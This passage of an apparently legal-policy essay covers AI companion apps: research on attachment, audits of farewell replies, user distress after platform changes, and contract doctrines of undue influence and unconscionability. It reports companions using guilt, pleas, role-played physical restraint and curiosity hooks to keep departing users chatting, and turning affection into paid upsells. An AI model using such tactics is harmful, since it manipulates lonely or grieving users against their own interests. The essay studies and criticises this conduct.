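People found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale at the first session, but by only 4 points at the twentieth. Participants became sadder each week about ending their conversations. Those with warm chatbots were about 6 points sadder about this than those with cold ones, and about 6 points more inclined to seek out AI companionship in future. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot even though this took extra time. People who had talked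 to it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it once.

The researchers then sorted participants by how their feelings had changed. For 45%, liking and wanting rose together, as one would expect with a pleasant habit. But 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency is forming. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed emotional subjects.

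These figures do not show that nearly a quarter of users are becoming addicted, because the categories record only the direction of change. A person who enjoyed the chatbot slightly less and missed it slightly more would count. Much of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants knew that their daily conversations were about to stop, and many people feel similar sadness at the end of a holiday. Still, the finding makes continued use weaker evidence that a person likes the chatbot.

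Kirk and colleagues also found that moderate warmth produced the most attachment, while the warmest setting put people off. They tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the typical 2025 model was close to that moderate setting. A company can therefore end up near the level of warmth that produces the most attachment without intending to make a companion.

Habit alone is a poor reason for legal concern. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming, yet few people would argue that adults need protection from them.

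Many people also have understandable reasons for staying. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with AI partners said that the partner was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening anyone else. One said that with AI "it's instant, immediate, and very easy". Many were also ashamed of the relationship and aware of the stigma. People can weigh the convenience for themselves, even if it makes dating a person seem harder.

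Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered both of Zhang and colleagues' surveys, 108 had stopped using the app by the second. Those who had used it most intensely at the start were more likely to have stayed. But people who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than those who had come for entertainment or out of curiosity. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that emotional attachment by itself makes it hard to leave.

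### What happens when a user says goodbye

Watching what happens when users try to leave is a more direct test of whether they are free to do so. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined how people end their conversations. In three sets of chats, between 11.5% and 23.2% included an explicit farewell, and in long conversations the share could exceed half. A farewell clearly signals to the app that the user is about to go.

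The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had a language model pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each app, and two people coded the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies included emotional manipulation. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, which does not match its app-by-app counts.) The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

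Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer, offered a reward for staying, or described physically holding the user back. In a few, it carried on as though the user had not spoken.

This kind of audit cannot show that the companies designed these replies. A model trained on human dialogue might produce clingy goodbyes without instruction, and several of these apps offer a wide range of characters. But most of the apps earn more from advertising or paid extras when people stay longer, so the companies have little reason to remove the behaviour, though the result for Flourish suggests that they could.

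To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once by pressing a button or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
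| A plea not to leave, since the companion exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one did. The reported rise of up to 14-fold comes from the last row of the table. It amounts to a little over three extra messages and about 80 extra seconds, because so few people carried on after a neutral goodbye.

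Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply, and the researchers tested which feelings explained the extra engagement. Enjoyment did not explain it, so a company could not fairly argue from these results that people stayed because they were having a good time. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, which makes users want to know more. The researchers read a sample of the conversations that continued after the hint and found a curious reply in every one.

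People angered by the chatbot's reply wrote back to object, so they sent more messages and more words, but their anger did not make them stay longer. The role-played grab drew replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Across all the conversations the researchers read, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One reassured a pleading companion that it had "been more than enough". Politeness seems to have kept some people talking after they had decided to leave.

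In another experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated the company behind it. The plea and the grab made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to complain about it. The hint did neither, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Customers' annoyance might therefore discourage companies from using the plea and the grab, but not the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

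Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, but the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and established users may respond differently. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, a largely speculative paper that proposes hypotheses for others to test, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out that a companion never ages, moves away or ends the relationship. They cite research on Replika users who felt obliged to look after their companion's apparent needs and ashamed of "abandoning" it by deleting an account. One man, having realised that his companion would cease to exist without him, could hardly bring himself to talk to it. He was free to close the account at any time, but his conscience made this hard. A company that has its companion plead with users when they leave is exploiting that conscience.

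The farewell experiments show that these tactics change what adults do without giving them anything they enjoy, but not that anyone is trapped. Television writers also end episodes on cliffhangers, and 80 seconds is little time to lose. Nobody has yet tested whether nightly hints or pleas lead to months of unwanted use, or to subscriptions that people would otherwise have cancelled. This evidence hardly supports calling a user's whole relationship with an app involuntary. Banning the tactics themselves needs much less proof, because contented users would lose nothing they value.

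### When the company takes the companion away

Users can also lose a companion they wanted to keep. In February 2023, amid pressure from regulators, Replika removed erotic role-play without advance notice. The companions were still there, but many users no longer recognised them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by De Freitas and others, which found that users mourned and that their mental health deteriorated. When another app, Soulmate, closed, a researcher collected accounts from 58 users. Many described the loss as a death, and many tried to rebuild their companion on another platform.

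Much the same thing happened with a general-purpose chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users were attached to. OpenAI had treated the change as an ordinary upgrade, but users protested, describing GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and some campaigned under the slogan #Keep4o. Like Replika's users, they had signed up for a service, which left the company fairly free to change it.

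Do and colleagues looked for a pattern across such events by compiling 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of these changes, they collected about seven million Reddit posts and comments from companion forums, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other things happening at the time, and classified the posts with software designed to detect the language of distress.

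After a typical change to an AI companion, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10%, of stress by 6% and of suicidal thinking by 11.5%. Stress then subsided gradually. The reaction was worse when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as access to a particular model or a kind of intimacy. The jump in the odds of suicidal expression was about 46% greater after these changes than after milder ones. Loneliness rose more sharply when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases.

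The estimated rise in suicidal expression is uncertain enough that its true value could be zero. Except where users lost access completely, the researchers included only changes that provoked a documented backlash, so the list omits changes that users accepted quietly. Distressed posts can also increase because more distressed people come to a forum, even if no one's health gets worse. Some of the 30 changes affected only children or teenagers. Do and colleagues present the results as changes in what communities express, not as clinical effects on individuals.

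Even so, the finding complicates any plan to protect users by restricting companions. Safety or regulatory concerns, including companies' own, lay behind 15 of the 30 changes. A law requiring companies to remove a feature at short notice could cause the kind of distress it was meant to prevent, probably most of all among the most attached users. Advance warning may reduce that distress. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached.

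The grief shows that the companion mattered to these users, and some of it may be a sign of dependence. But people also grieve for a dog or a local pub that has closed, and nobody concludes that they were not free to enjoy it. Posts on a forum can't show whether the attachment undermined users' freedom.

### How many are dependent, and who they are

No study described here gives a reliable figure for how many adults are dependent on a companion. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 4% of British adults used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but daily use does not necessarily mean dependence. Their 23% figure describes a pattern that emerged in a trial that required participants to talk to a chatbot every weekday. Reddit studies cannot produce a rate, because nobody knows how many contented users never post.

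Researchers know even less about who is at risk. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that people who formed strong emotional attachments tended to end the month lonelier, and that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. The participants were also unlike the users legislators worry about most. Over 70% had never used a companion chatbot, and after a week the group's average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future studies look at loneliness, support from friends and family, previous mental health and why people start using companions.

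A casino can sometimes spot a gambler who is losing more than he can afford, but a companion company may see only that someone talks to the app for three hours a night. That person could just as easily be an isolated woman who badly needs the company as a man who is neglecting his marriage. If nobody can tell them apart, a legislature must either apply the same limit to both or let users decide for themselves whether they need one.

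Longer trials would help, since the longest randomised trials here lasted four weeks and none of them recruited existing companion users and asked some to cut back. Yuan and colleagues argue that assigning people to use a companion at random would be neither practical nor ethical. That is a fair objection to giving someone an AI partner for a year, but researchers could instead offer existing users a daily time limit or a way to bar themselves from the app, and see whether they were better off six months later. The companies could also check their own records for how often people say goodnight and then stay for another hour.

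## Could a user undo an agreement made under an AI companion's influence?

The farewell experiments measured pleas that took up a minute or so of users' time. A companion could use the same kind of plea to sell something. Suppose the 70-year-old widower, who pays $20 a month for his companion and chats to it in the evenings, has begun to ask it about his pension and savings. At two in the morning on his wedding anniversary, it tells him that it is frightened of losing him and that a "forever" plan would keep them together, but the offer ends at dawn. He has $12,000 in savings and buys the plan for $9,000.

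He was of sound mind, saw the price and knew that the companion was software, so he could not easily claim that he lacked capacity or misunderstood the deal. His best claim is undue influence, a doctrine that lets a person undo a transaction that someone obtained by abusing a relationship of trust or dependence.

### Pressure and trust

The leading modern English authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which settled eight disputes over wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' debts. In the main speech, Lord Nicholls said that courts ask how a person came to intend the transaction. If improper means produced that intention, the transaction cannot stand, even though the person meant to go through with it.

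Undue influence can be actual or presumed. Actual undue influence is overt pressure or coercion, which a claimant has to prove. According to *Undue influence collatory case*, a note from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, the Privy Council remarked in 2022 that illegitimate threats are better treated as duress, a separate doctrine. Presumed undue influence arises from a relationship in which one person has gained a hold over another and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without any persuasion. In these cases, a court can infer the abuse from the circumstances.

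American courts have also dealt with pressure where no special relationship existed. The best-known example is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He said he had gone 40 hours without sleep when his principal and superintendent came to his flat. They told him to resign at once, said there was no time to see a lawyer, and warned that the district would otherwise dismiss him and publicise the case. He resigned. A month later the charges were dropped, and he sued to get his job back.

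The court found no relationship of trust, and no duress because the district was entitled to start dismissal proceedings. But it held that these facts, if true, could amount to undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It listed the usual signs: an odd time or place, a demand to finish immediately, dire warnings about delay, several persuaders against one person, and no chance to get advice. The ruling allowed Odorizzi's claim to proceed without deciding whether his account was true.

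The widower could point to the hour, the deadline, the companion's messages about fearing to lose him and the absence of anyone else to ask. He could also point to his grief, since the court accepted that emotional anguish can make a person unduly susceptible. But the court also warned that nobody may use the doctrine to escape an ordinary bad bargain. A woman who buys an unfashionable dress because the saleswoman charmed her has to keep it. Buying an upgrade that a companion mentions once, on an ordinary afternoon, is much more like buying that dress.

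Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. Marketing an AI companion as a friend encourages users to make that assumption.

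### Who has to explain the purchase

In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the case behind the English rules, a woman joined a religious community, took a vow of poverty and gave her assets to its leader without taking independent advice. Ridge (2024) recounts in *Equitable Undue Influence and Religion* that the leader gained nothing personally and spent the income on welfare work in the slums. The judges found no bullying, only the influence that came with the vows and the rules of the house. They would still have undone the gifts if she had not waited too long to ask.

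According to Lord Nicholls, someone making such a claim must prove that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over them. They must also prove that the transaction calls for explanation because ordinary motives do not readily account for it. If they prove both, the other party must produce evidence that the claimant acted freely, and loses if it cannot.

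In some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law assumes that one party had influence over the other, so the claimant does not have to prove they trusted the other party. The law makes no such assumption about marriage, because it is not strange for a wife to make a large gift to her husband out of affection. When the UK Supreme Court in 2025 called husband and wife an obvious example of a relationship at risk of undue influence, the Oxford law professor Robert Stevens objected that the law has no special rule about spouses (Stevens (2025), in *UKSC on undue influence*).

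The widower would therefore probably not get an automatic presumption if his companion was sold as a romantic partner, and he would have to prove that he trusted it. A user of a chatbot sold as a therapist would have a stronger case for comparing it to a doctor. Undue influence is usually hard to prove, as the trade publication WealthBriefingAsia notes in a comment on the 2025 case. The widower might find it easier than most claimants if the app has kept a full transcript of his questions about his pension and the companion's replies.

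The purchase also calls for explanation, because $9,000 would pay for more than 37 years of the ordinary $20 monthly subscription and he is 70. A $15 virtual rose would not call for explanation, and neither would the subscription. The judges in *Allcard* said that when a gift is small, the claimant must prove that the other person actually used their influence. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume abuse behind every birthday present or reasonable solicitor's bill.

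The company would now have to show that he chose freely. *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal, shows how hard that can be. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone, depended on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, for shopping, meals and conversation. He offered her his investments several times before she accepted them. They were worth £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets. The trial judge believed that the idea was entirely his and that she had put no pressure on him.

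The appeal judges set the gift aside anyway. Osborn had asked Pritler whether he was sure, but she never told him the total, how little he would have left, or that he would owe nearly £50,000 in tax for cashing in the investments. Nobody advised him. One judge quoted a textbook's explanation that the problem in such cases is "not lack of understanding but lack of independence".

By that standard, a button asking the widower "Are you sure?" or a reminder that his companion is not human would do little to help the company. The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that an independent, qualified person explained the transaction first. If his daughter, an accountant, had gone through the figures with him and he had bought the plan a week later, a court might well hold him to it. But the House of Lords treated such advice as evidence that a person acted freely, not as a guarantee, because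 someone can fully understand a gift and still be under another person's influence.

An American widower might find it harder to undo the agreement, because the Restatement requires unfair persuasion and Pritler's neighbour had not persuaded him of anything. The companion's dawn deadline would matter more in California than in London.

If he won, his remedy would be rescission, which unwinds a voidable contract. The whole contract would be undone, including the term that made every purchase final, so the company would return the $9,000 and he would give up the plan. He might have to pay for the months he had used. In *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), the High Court of Australia required an allowance to the other side as a condition of setting aside a deed concerning an elderly man's land. Even so, he would get his money back, which the defence Shiffrin described would not achieve.

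### The solicitor who bought a house

The closest human parallel to his case is the Australian case of Louis Diprose, a solicitor who was infatuated with Carol Louth. According to Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose*, he wrote her love poems, followed her from Tasmania to Adelaide, bought her a television and a washing machine, and paid some of her bills. She turned down his marriage proposal and made it clear that she did not share his feelings.

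In 1985 she told him that she was about to lose her home and would kill herself if she did. In fact her brother-in-law, who owned the house, had only suggested that she might pay more rent or put her name on a housing list. Diprose bought the house for $58,000 and, at her insistence, put it in her name. Three years later they quarrelled and he asked for it back. The trial judge found that she had manufactured an "atmosphere of crisis", and in 1992 the High Court of Australia upheld his decision that she could not keep the house.

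Discussions of undue influence often cite *Louth v Diprose*, but the court decided it as unconscionable conduct, which depends on whether someone exploited a weakness they knew about. *Defendant-sided unjust factors* (Sheehan, 2018) makes a similar distinction, basing undue influence on the abuse of deferential trust. Diprose was in love with Louth and she exploited that, but he did not defer to her judgement or leave his affairs in her hands.

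The precedent is less useful to the widower than the story suggests, because the majority relied on Louth's dishonesty. Justice Deane said that the case did not rest on infatuation alone, and that the court had applied equity, the branch of law that judges developed to correct unfair results, to prevent Diprose's "victimisation", not to rescue him from his own foolishness. A companion that says it is frightened when it can feel nothing is clearly similar to Louth's false claim that she faced eviction. But Louth knew she was deceiving Diprose, and it is hard to say the same of software.

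Justice Toohey dissented. Diprose was an experienced adult and a lawyer, the purchase had been his idea, and Louth had never given him false hope. Much of that would also count against the widower, but not the last point. Louth told Diprose that she did not love him, whereas a romantic AI companion tells its user that it loves them, because the company sells affection.

### Whose influence is it?

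In all these cases, one human being had a hold over another. Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant begin with the difficulty of applying the doctrine of undue influence to AI in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (2026). Courts have generally applied the doctrine between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. Paterson and Bant accept that AI systems can strengthen people's decisions by adding expertise and personal data, but see a risk that the systems will exert undue influence over users' choices.

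A company could base several defences on that. It could argue that the companion is not a legal person, so nobody in law influenced the widower. It could also argue that software has no intention of abusing anyone, and that no employee told the companion to mention his anniversary, since a model trained on human conversation generated the words.

The first defence is weaker than it looks, because the widower's contract is with the company. A school district cannot visit anyone's flat either, but Odorizzi's district still had to answer for what his superiors said when they visited him. The comparison isn't exact, since his superiors were people whom the law recognises as agents. But a court could treat the companion's messages as the company's sales talk, just as it would attribute a misleading recorded message to the firm that plays it.

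Alternatively, a court could treat the companion as an outsider to the contract. In the mortgage cases, the husbands exerted the influence, and the wives argued that the banks, which held the contracts, had notice of it. Under section 177 of the Restatement, a victim of an outsider's influence can undo the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. A companion company provides a service in return, so the dispute would be about what it had reason to know. A company that can read its own chat logs, in an industry where audits of manipulative replies have been published, would struggle to claim it didn't know. The rule assumes that the outsider is a person, so a court would have to stretch it to cover an AI companion.

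The lack of intent matters less in English law than in Australian law. The judges in *Allcard* said that courts undo such gifts as a matter of public policy, without finding that the recipient did anything wrong. The England and Wales Court of Appeal applied that reasoning to Osborn, whose lawyer argued that her behaviour had been beyond reproach. If a neighbour like Osborn, who asked for nothing, can lose a gift, a company cannot save its sale merely by showing that it gave no instruction. Lord Nicholls's account is less favourable to claimants, because he described the presumption as evidence that the stronger party had preferred its own interests. Software has no interests of its own, but the company does, and it kept the $9,000.

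Marks reports in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin regard AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would judge them by objective standards instead of looking for intent. Those standards include the duties of loyalty that the law places on trustees and advisers. Marks argues that systems sold as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate the trust on which those duties have always depended.

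The company's best remaining argument is that the widower trusted the character, not the company, which he may never have thought about. The answer has to be that the company built the character to win his trust and then sold to him through it. That seems right when the companion has been advising him about his savings, but it is less convincing for someone who enjoys flirting with a fictional pirate and would never ask it for financial advice. Courts would have to look at how each person used the app, which makes the doctrine fair to individuals but a slow and expensive way to police an industry.

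### Payments too small to challenge

Most companion apps would not need to sell a $9,000 plan to take that much from a user. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a man whose wife discovered that he had spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. If he spent it in hundreds of small payments, each would look like the $15 rose, too small to call for explanation. The judges who undid Pritler's gift treated four cheques as one transaction, but he had signed over his investments within about two weeks under a single decision. Two years of impulse purchases are harder to treat as one transaction.

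Mauricio Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, is more concerned with how such sales reach the user. He describes a test by the researcher Claire Boine, who set Replika to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the companion said that it missed her and offered a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, suggestive picture and asked her to subscribe to see it clearly. Figueroa worries that advertising could go further. Someone who confides that they feel ugly might get sympathy and then a recommendation for a beauty product, in the same tone and with no sign that anyone paid for it.

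Figueroa proposes using consumer law to prohibit undisclosed promotion within this kind of emotional exchange. European rules already treat a commercial practice as misleading if it hides its commercial purpose and is likely to lead people into decisions they would not otherwise make. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could write a rule under its existing powers. Neither route would require an individual user to prove trust, and a regulator could act before anyone lost their savings. Figueroa concedes that companion apps have not yet fully adopted such advertising, although OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

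Disclosure may not be enough, however. The widower already knew that the "forever" plan was for sale and who was selling it, so he would have learned nothing new from an "advertisement" label. Figueroa also suggests a stricter rule, under which state companion laws would keep advertising out of the dialogue and stop companies from attributing it to the companion's persona. If that rule also covered a company's own upgrades, it would address the widower's case. The company could still sell the plan on an ordinary payment page, where contented customers who wanted it could buy it.

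### Undoing the purchase but not the relationship

If a court undid the widower's purchase, he could still use his companion, and could go back to paying $20 a month that same evening. The judges in *Allcard* did not condemn the sisterhood or suggest that women should not join it. Lord Justice Bowen said that the donor kept an absolute right to deal with her property as she chose, and that the restriction fell on the conscience of the person who received it. Lord Justice Lindley said that the doctrine exists to save people from being victimised by others, not from their own folly, in a passage that The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and Its Responsibilities* quoted with approval. A law to stop adults from loving chatbots would therefore need a different justification.

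The doctrine also depends on the user wanting to undo the agreement. Because the contract is voidable, his daughter cannot cancel it for him merely because she disapproves, and while he is attached to the companion he has little reason to complain. If he leaves it, he has to act reasonably soon. The woman in *Allcard* lost because she let years pass after leaving the community, which the court took as confirming her gift. Pritler never complained, but a cousin, acting for his estate, recovered the money after he died.

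## When is a companion app's bargain too unfair to enforce?

To undo his $9,000 "forever" plan for undue influence, the widower would have to prove that he trusted his companion. If he couldn't, he might still argue that the bargain was unconscionable. American courts judge this by how the parties made the contract and how one-sided its terms are, while Australian courts ask whether one party knowingly took advantage of the other's weakness.

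### A stereo and five years of furniture

The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Between 1957 and 1962, Williams bought household goods on instalments from a store in Washington, D.C., while raising seven children on $218 a month from the government. The store knew this, because the back of her last contract listed the amount and her social worker's name. That contract was for a stereo priced at $514.95. She owed only $164 on everything else, but an obscure clause in the printed form spread each payment across all her purchases, so she would own none of them until she had paid for them all. When she fell behind, the store tried to repossess everything she had bought since December 1957.

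A lower court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help her. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority on appeal, held that courts did have the power. He wrote that unconscionability generally includes "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party and terms that unreasonably favour the other. People who sign without reading normally bear the risk. But when someone with little bargaining power signs a commercially unreasonable contract, knowing little or nothing of its terms, Wright doubted that they had consented to all of it. The judges sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams's own contract was unconscionable.

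Most American states have written this power into law by adopting section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commerce. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-302*, a judge who finds that a clause was unconscionable when the parties made the contract may refuse to enforce the whole contract, strike out the clause or limit its effect. The section was written for sales of goods, and an app subscription looks more like a service, but courts can apply the same rule by analogy.

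### A signature in the kitchen

The Australian doctrine took its modern form in a case about a bank and two elderly parents. In 1977 Vincenzo Amadio's building company was insolvent. Bradshaw (2021), an Australian lawyer, recounts that the Commercial Bank of Australia had made the company look solvent by honouring some of its cheques and not others. The bank then agreed to a $270,000 overdraft if Amadio's parents mortgaged their property. They were Italian migrants in their seventies with limited English, and their son told them that the mortgage covered $50,000 for six months, when in fact their liability had no limit. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* describes how the bank manager came to their home for the signatures and explained nothing. When the company could not pay, the bank prepared to sell the property. In 1983 the High Court of Australia let the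 parents out of the deal, with one of the five judges dissenting.

Courts still use two statements of the rule from that case, both of which appear in the High Court of Australia's *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013). Justice Mason asked whether some "condition or circumstance" seriously affected a person's ability to judge their own best interests, and whether the other party knew or ought to have known this and took unfair advantage of it. Justice Deane added that once the weaker party proves a special disability that was evident to the stronger one, the stronger party must show the transaction was fair, just and reasonable. Earlier judges had listed poverty, illness, old age, drunkenness and lack of education among the possible disabilities. Consumer legislation also gives the doctrine statutory force, as Paterson and Ryan (2013) explain.

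An American court can strike out a clause even if the company knew nothing about the particular customer, whereas an Australian court applying *Amadio* looks mainly at what the company knew and did.

### The gambler and the private jet

A companion company defending itself in Australia would probably cite the case of Harry Kakavas, who lost 20.5 million Australian dollars playing baccarat at Crown's Melbourne casino between June 2005 and August 2006 and sued to get it back.

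Crown had known Kakavas since 1994, when he was 27 and lost $110,000 of his father's money and defrauded a finance company of about $286,000. He blamed a gambling addiction. Crown's staff were sceptical, but they sent him to its programme for problem gamblers, and in 1996 a psychologist diagnosed him as a "classic pathological gambler". By then he had barred himself from Crown. He served four months in jail in 1998 and then asked to come back, but Crown kept him out because he was facing armed robbery charges. By 2001 he had also barred himself from two other Australian casinos, and the New South Wales police commissioner had excluded him from one in Sydney.

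In 2004 Crown's executives heard that he had done well in business and was losing heavily in Las Vegas. They decided to let him return if a psychologist or psychiatrist confirmed that he no longer had a gambling problem. The psychologist who had diagnosed him refused. A senior Crown officer urged him to "try any psychologist", and he found one who reported that she could not assess whether he was fit to return, but passed on his claim that he "had conquered his past demons". Crown accepted her report.

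Kakavas bargained hard over the terms of his return. Crown gave him the use of its private jet, free accommodation, gifts of cash known as "lucky money", rebates on his losses and credit. When he ran out of money on a trip in July 2005, the casino took him to his bank, where he withdrew $345,000. Crown lent him the same amount, and he lost it all. Over 28 visits he bet $1.479 billion. He was sometimes far ahead, and one day in March 2006 he left with a cheque for $10 million on top of his own stake.

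The trial judge found that Crown had competed for the business of a man who was already gambling elsewhere, and had not set out to trap him. In the High Court, his lawyers therefore stopped arguing that Crown had lured him in. They argued instead that his urge to gamble left him unable to judge his own interests while he was at the table, and that Crown had exploited this.

All seven judges rejected the claim. They accepted the diagnosis but held that it did not show how much control Kakavas had. His own expert had testified that he would find a casino's inducements "virtually impossible" to resist. Crown's expert thought that such gamblers find it harder to stop but still make choices, and the facts supported that view. Kakavas had stayed away for five months in the middle of the period, had once refused to play because Crown would not agree to the betting limit he wanted, and could have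 barred himself again. He had also decided to make each trip while he was away from the gaming tables.

The judges also held that Crown had not knowingly exploited Kakavas. Even if Crown could have discovered his condition by asking more questions, that was not enough unless it had deliberately avoided finding out. A court needs "proof of a predatory state of mind" before it takes away the benefit of a bargain, and indifference to the other party's interests does not meet that standard. Kakavas had presented himself as a successful businessman who could afford to lose, and Crown's staff had believed him.

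The judges also thought it odd to call either side of a bet a victim, since the casino and the gambler each openly try to take the other's money. They contrasted Kakavas with a widowed pensioner whom a casino invites to cash her pension cheque and gamble with the proceeds, and said one might sensibly call her treatment victimisation.

Robinson, in *The Conscience of the King*, argues that the decision narrows the doctrine's protection. Crown had sent Kakavas for treatment and knew that his former psychologist would not clear him. If that does not amount to knowledge of a serious weakness, few customers will be able to prove that a company knew of theirs.

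### A casino that says it loves you

The man who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend would have much the same problem as Kakavas. He presumably made many separate payments, and between them he could have deleted the app. Even a diagnosis of addiction would not help him unless it had left him unable to make sensible decisions about the money. The High Court also remarked that neither side had found a successful claim for net losses from many transactions over many months.

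Some of the court's reasoning applies less well to companion apps. Kakavas lived in Queensland and had to travel to Melbourne to gamble there, so it was easy to find that a calm decision to go had preceded every loss. A companion is on the phone beside the bed, and if it messages first, the user may never make a separate decision to go back. A casino also doesn't pretend to want the gambler to win. The judges saw nothing "surreptitious" in Crown's conduct, but that is harder to say of a sales pitch from a character that claims to love the customer.

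Companion users also tend to disclose the kind of weakness that Kakavas hid. The widower has told his companion about his grief, his pension and his savings, so the company has a written record of his weakness. But if no employee has read that record, a court may treat its contents only as something the company could have known. The High Court quoted an earlier judge's remark that in commercial dealings "means of knowledge are not actual knowledge". That approach creates a bad incentive, because a company that monitors its users for distress takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. The rule about deliberately shutting one's eyes would catch some companies, but only those that already suspected a problem.

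The widower's own claim is stronger, because his situation is much closer to the pensioner's than to the high roller's. He spent most of his savings on one purchase, at the invitation of a companion that could take the date into account. To win in Australia, he would still need evidence that someone at the company knew how such offers affected people like him, such as a test showing that bereaved users bought more when the companion sounded frightened.

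### What users sign

Few users know what they have agreed to. *Abuse of Contract* (Cherry, 2026) cites a study in which consumers opened software licence terms 0.08% of the time. It also describes the case of Jeffrey Piccolo, whose wife died of an allergic reaction after a meal at a Disney resort in Florida. Disney argued that he could not take his claim to court because he had accepted an arbitration clause years earlier, when he signed up for a free trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry. Cherry says it is unclear whether Disney would have won, because courts are unpredictable about standard terms, even those that seem to overreach.

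Courts would probably enforce Replika's rules on automatic renewal and refunds against monthly customers, who lose at most the rest of a month when they cancel. Customers can understand that arrangement, and it's common in the trade. Custom matters because Judge Wright adopted a test of whether terms are extreme by the "business practices of the time and place", and even a harsh clause is harder to call extreme if every app has it. The no-refund rule looks much worse for the $9,000 plan, since the company would keep all the money even if the widower left after a week.

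OpenAI's arbitration clause and liability cap matter too, since many people turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. OpenAI could argue that users have a meaningful choice because they can opt out of arbitration in the first 30 days. But people who never open the terms will not learn about the opt-out, and the 30 days may end before a user becomes attached to the chatbot or has anything to dispute. The cap seems reasonable if the service loses someone's recipes, but it would look very one-sided if the chatbot had contributed to a serious injury.

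Unconscionability is most useful against clauses like these. Shiffrin pointed out that it works only as a defence, but an injured user who sues for negligence can raise it if the company relies on its liability cap.

Judges often cite competition as a reason to enforce standard terms. Cherry quotes a federal appeals court's argument that sellers in a competitive market have to offer terms buyers find acceptable, and that harsher terms lead to lower prices. This may be true for someone choosing between Replika and its rivals for the first time, but after three years no competitor sells the companion the user is attached to.

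Character.AI is the best example involving data. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, notes that its terms give the company perpetual and irrevocable rights over what users write, including intimate disclosures, even after they delete their accounts. The company has a sensible reason to want some lasting rights, because other people may be using a character that a departing user created. It is much harder to see why it needs permanent rights over users' private confessions. An American judge who thought the clause went too far could limit it, for example by letting the company keep the character but not the private conversations.

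The *Amadio* test would give users little help against any of these clauses. Companies write standard terms before they know anything about an individual user, so it is difficult to show that a clause exploited that user's known weakness.

### The power to rewrite the companion

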